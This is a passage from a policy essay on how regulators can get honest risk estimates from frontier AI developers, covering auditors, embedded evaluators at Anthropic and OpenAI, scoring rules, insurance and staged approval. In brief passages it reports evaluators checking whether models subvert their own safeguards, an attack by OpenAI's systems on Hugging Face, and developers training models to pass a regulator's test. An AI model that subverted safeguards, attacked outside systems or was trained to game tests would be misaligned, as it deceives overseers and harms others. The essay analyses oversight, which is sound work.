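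Shopping around for a verifier can mislead the public even if every verifier is honest. Suppose three verifiers estimate Finch's risk, each with a typical error of a factor of ten, and Harrow publishes only the lowest estimate. That estimate is typically too low by a factor of seven, the same as when a buyer picks the applicant with the lowest estimate from three that are equally risky. To avoid this, Harrow would have to commit to one verifier before work starts and publish whatever that verifier finds.

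In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and to set their own criteria instead of confirming the company's. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, would be able to withdraw accreditation.

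Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four levels. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the next relies less on what the company says. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The perfect check in the costly-verification model is therefore still a research goal.

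If the government pays the verifiers, it also has to decide what to pay them for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a market of private regulators in which AI companies see how good their regulator is and then decide how careful to be. In their model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because a good regulator deters its companies from taking risks and so has nothing to catch. It then earns nothing and stops investing in good tests.

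Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. Suppose the government pays a regulator 2 units per company and good testing costs 1, so a regulator that tests well keeps 1 unit. If a regulator spends nothing on testing, its companies take risks, but it keeps both units unless the government finds out. The government therefore has to discover more than half of such cases to make good testing more profitable. It might manage that for faulty safeguards, which it can test again, but it is unlikely to do so for an underestimated risk of a rare catastrophe.

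### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR would have "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and computing credit, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

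An assessment METR published on 5 November shows what such access can add. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

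In its public report in August, Anthropic described AI's effect on its research speed as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a factor above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public description matched Anthropic's central estimate, but only readers of both versions could see how much doubt it left out.

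METR could publish its conclusion, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR has less to gain from a low figure than Anthropic does, but nobody else can repeat the work.

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower terms. On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their own safeguards, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask for non-public information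 to be redacted. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

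OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

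Apollo and Transluce are both allowed to tell the public what OpenAI refused them. This matters because readers can count a gap against a developer only if they know about it. Even then, they can't tell whether a refusal protects a trade secret or hides a fault.

OpenAI's principles for assessors also call for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Users benefit from the fixes, but if the final report described only the repaired system, the developer's original mistake would be missing from the record a regulator needs for a baseline. The evaluator should publish the original finding alongside the fix.

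An evaluator that takes no money from the company can still depend on it. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI, so it will write its first report while its future access is undecided. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Developers chose all of these evaluators. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, were assigned at random, and they became more truthful under a package that also included central fees and repeat measurements.

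### Charging for a wrong forecast

A regulator could also let developers state any risk they like and charge them according to what happens. Meteorologists have long scored weather forecasts with formulas designed to reward honesty. Under one such formula, the logarithmic rule, a forecaster that gives an event probability p pays −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, multiplied by a fixed stake. If the forecaster really believes the probability is q, stating p instead raises its expected charge by

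q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

times the stake. This is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so honesty is always cheapest.

For rare catastrophes, understating the risk adds very little to the expected charge. If Harrow believes that Finch's yearly risk is 1 in 20,000 and states 1 in 100,000, its expected charge rises by 0.00004 times the stake. If approval is worth $50 million, the stake would have to be about $1.2 trillion to cancel the gain. Harrow would owe nearly all of the extra charge only after an attack, when it could not pay.

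Liability has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, a developer seeking an approval worth $50 million would pay only a tenth of the $10 billion harm from an accident. If it had to pay in full and knew the true risk was 1 in 100, it would expect to pay $100 million, more than the approval is worth, and would not apply. But if it believed the risk was 1 in 1,000, it would expect to pay $10 million and would go ahead. Full liability removes a developer's reason to shade its risk estimate but does not correct an honest error. It is also hard to achieve, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

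### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Insurance could help with both problems, because an insurer makes its own estimate of the risk and loses money if that estimate is too low. The LawAI essay argues for compulsory liability insurance over hired verifiers for this reason.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge riskier companies more, make them bear part of each loss, inspect their practices, or refuse to cover them. These measures have the most room to help where companies could not pay for the harm they cause, expect a government bailout, or neglect safety in a race for customers. Trout finds several such problems in frontier AI, including overconfidence and the winner's curse in a young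 industry with many start-ups. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

Competition among insurers can bring back the winner's curse. If three insurers make honest estimates of Harrow's risk and Harrow takes the cheapest policy, it will usually buy from the insurer that underestimated the risk the most. Critics of regulation by insurance also point to insurers that have knowingly underpriced risk to gain market share.

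Trout therefore favours a narrow insurance mandate, covering catastrophic risks and designed to produce one specialised insurer, over simply requiring developers to buy insurance. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Trout would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a captive would let a developer judge its own risk again. Members of a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to want its rivals inspected. But they would also all want low premiums, and could all be too optimistic together.

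Rare catastrophes are a problem here as well, because the extra premium may be too small to fund a check of the stated risk. Suppose Harrow must carry $1 billion of cover. Ignoring overheads and the cost of capital, the fair premium is $10,000 a year at its stated risk of 1 in 100,000 and $50,000 at the true risk of 1 in 20,000. An insurer that discovered the error could charge $40,000 a year more, which would probably not pay for a good laboratory trial. An insurer that missed it could charge too little for decades without receiving a claim.

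Trout still expects insurance to be particularly effective for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them and people misjudge them badly. A single insurer covering all the large developers could spread the cost of investigating among them. But premiums alone would rarely justify the expense, so the insurer's mandate would have to require it to investigate.

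### Forecasts that events can test

All of these charges work better when they apply to smaller, more frequent events. Suppose Harrow states that attackers will get past Finch's safeguards in 1 attempt in 1,000 but believes the figure is 1 in 200. If independent testers make 10,000 attempts, understating the rate raises Harrow's expected charge by about 40 times the stake. A stake of $1.2 million would then cancel a $50 million gain, compared with the $1.2 trillion needed for the yearly forecast of an attack. The testers can expect about fifty successes, enough to show that Harrow's stated figure was wrong even if Harrow had believed it.

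A developer could also break its forecast of a catastrophe into steps and let the regulator score the ones it can observe. Suppose Harrow's figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from multiplying three others: a 1 in 10 chance that a capable attacker tries to use Finch in a given year, a 1 in 100 chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards, and a 1 in 100 chance that Finch's help then enables a catastrophe. Testers can measure the second figure within weeks. If it turns out to be 1 in 20, the total rises to 1 in 20,000. The other two remain guesses, and a developer that wanted a low total could be optimistic about those instead.

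Frequent forecasts can be checked only if someone records the outcomes. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI was developing a framework for reporting serious cases of misaligned behaviour and monitoring its frontier models, including those in internal use. OpenAI also supports a duty to notify organisations promptly when a model breaks through their security. Such reports could supply the outcomes, but developers would also have to forecast the number of incidents beforehand. Someone else would have to search for the incidents, because a developer could make its own low forecast come true by not looking for them.

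Ranking developers by their scores would again reward optimism. Suppose three developers forecast an event that has a 10% chance of happening each year. Two say 10% and the third says 1%. In nine years out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the third developer has the best score. A prize for the best score would therefore usually go to the most optimistic developer, so the regulator should charge each developer based on its own score, regardless of how it ranks.

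### One test for every applicant

In a common test, the regulator runs the same procedure on every system, so developers cannot choose a favourable setting or report the best of ten attempts. The closest example so far is METR's four-company pilot, which was designed to be repeated periodically rather than timed to product releases. A fixed schedule also stops companies from choosing a convenient date.

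Developers can still train a model to pass the regulator's test. Suppose the test has 1,000 dangerous requests and Finch complies with 5% of them. If Harrow obtains half the list and trains Finch to refuse those requests, the measured rate falls to 2.5% even if Finch is no safer on any other request. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep the requests secret and replace them often. Honest errors would also remain, because the test would miss the same kinds of danger in every applicant's model.

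A test of the finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

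### Paying someone to argue the other side

A regulator could pay a reviewer with the same access as the developer to write the strongest case that the system is unsafe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes close to this, proposing that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. A reviewer arguing against the developer can expose selective evidence and find honest mistakes that the developer's staff miss because they share the same assumptions. For example, the six reviewers who tried to refute DeepMind's safety case found that it never defined "severe harm".

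Bova and colleagues' result suggests that the regulator should not pay opponents only for the faults they find. Opponents paid this way would avoid careful developers, whose cases would probably earn them little, or pad their reports with trivial objections. It would be safer to pay a fixed fee and deduct from it if a later review finds a serious fault that the opponent missed.

The regulator must also avoid splitting the difference between opposing estimates. If Harrow states 1 in 100,000 and its opponent states 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000. Harrow can move that to about 1 in 32,000 by stating 1 in a million instead. The opponent can exaggerate too, and the outcome then depends on which side exaggerates more. Opposing cases are more useful for finding claims to check than for producing a number.

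### Approval in stages

With staged approval, a developer first releases its system to a small group and earns wider release as evidence accumulates. An optimistic risk estimate then gains the developer only a limited first release, so it has less reason to shade the estimate. The new evidence also corrects unintentional errors. If a buyer picks the system with the lowest stated risk from three equally risky ones, that figure is typically too low by a factor of seven, but a fresh test of the chosen system doesn't have this bias. The buyer should judge the system on the new result alone, because averaging the two figures would still give an estimate that is too low by a factor of about 2.6.

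A first stage without serious incidents is stronger evidence of safety when it includes more users. If 3,000 people use Finch for a year without a serious incident, the yearly risk per user could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Harrow would need 30,000 users to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000. This works for harmful medical advice but not for a biological attack, which could happen for the first time at any stage.

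A developer could game the scheme by choosing cautious first users or by watching them more closely than later ones. Approval may also become hard to withdraw once thousands of businesses rely on the system, just as Sweden rarely cancels a railway once it is in the plan. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. If approvals lapsed in the same way, Harrow would have to justify continuing after a major change to Finch, rather than the regulator having to justify stopping it. The first stage should also begin before release, since a company's own staff use its most capable models first.

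### Choosing without a ranking

A buyer can stop rewarding the lowest stated risk by treating every system below a safety limit as equally acceptable, then choosing by price, quality or lot. Suppose three systems each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, their risk estimates have honest errors of a factor of ten, and the limit is 1 in 100. If the buyer draws lots among those that pass, the winner's stated risk is typically too low by a factor of about two, compared with seven if the buyer picks the lowest. A developer comfortably below the limit also has little reason to understate its risk.

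Dropping the ranking discards information about which system is safest. If the true risks are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, a buyer who ranks by stated risk picks the safest system 73% of the time, but one who draws lots among those that pass picks it only 46% of the time. Dropping the ranking therefore makes most sense when the systems are probably similar or the evidence is weak. Developers near the limit would still be tempted to understate their risk, and choosing by price could favour a company that had saved money on safeguards.

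These remedies address different problems, so a regulator would probably need several of them:

| Remedy | Problem addressed | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the strongest claim | Shading | Mathematical proof | Needs a check that reveals the truth, and favours applicants that are hard to inspect |
| Assessors the developer does not choose | Mainly shading | Field experiment with pollution auditors | Needs measurements that someone can repeat |
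| Evaluators inside the company, by invitation | Both | A few reviews and pilots in 2026 | The developer controls access and redactions |
| Scoring forecasts | Both, for frequent events | Mathematical proof and use in weather forecasting | Almost no effect on forecasts of rare catastrophes |
| Liability | Shading | Economic theory | Companies cannot pay for the largest harms |
| Insurance | Both | Successes and failures in other industries | Competing insurers may underprice, and rare risks earn small premiums |
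| Common tests | Mainly shading | METR's pilot with four companies | Developers can train for the test, and everyone shares its errors |
| Opposing cases | Both | Outside review of one DeepMind safety case | Both sides may exaggerate |
| Staged approval | Both | Statistical theory | A clean early stage says little about catastrophes |
| Dropping the ranking | Both | Statistical theory | Discards real differences in safety |
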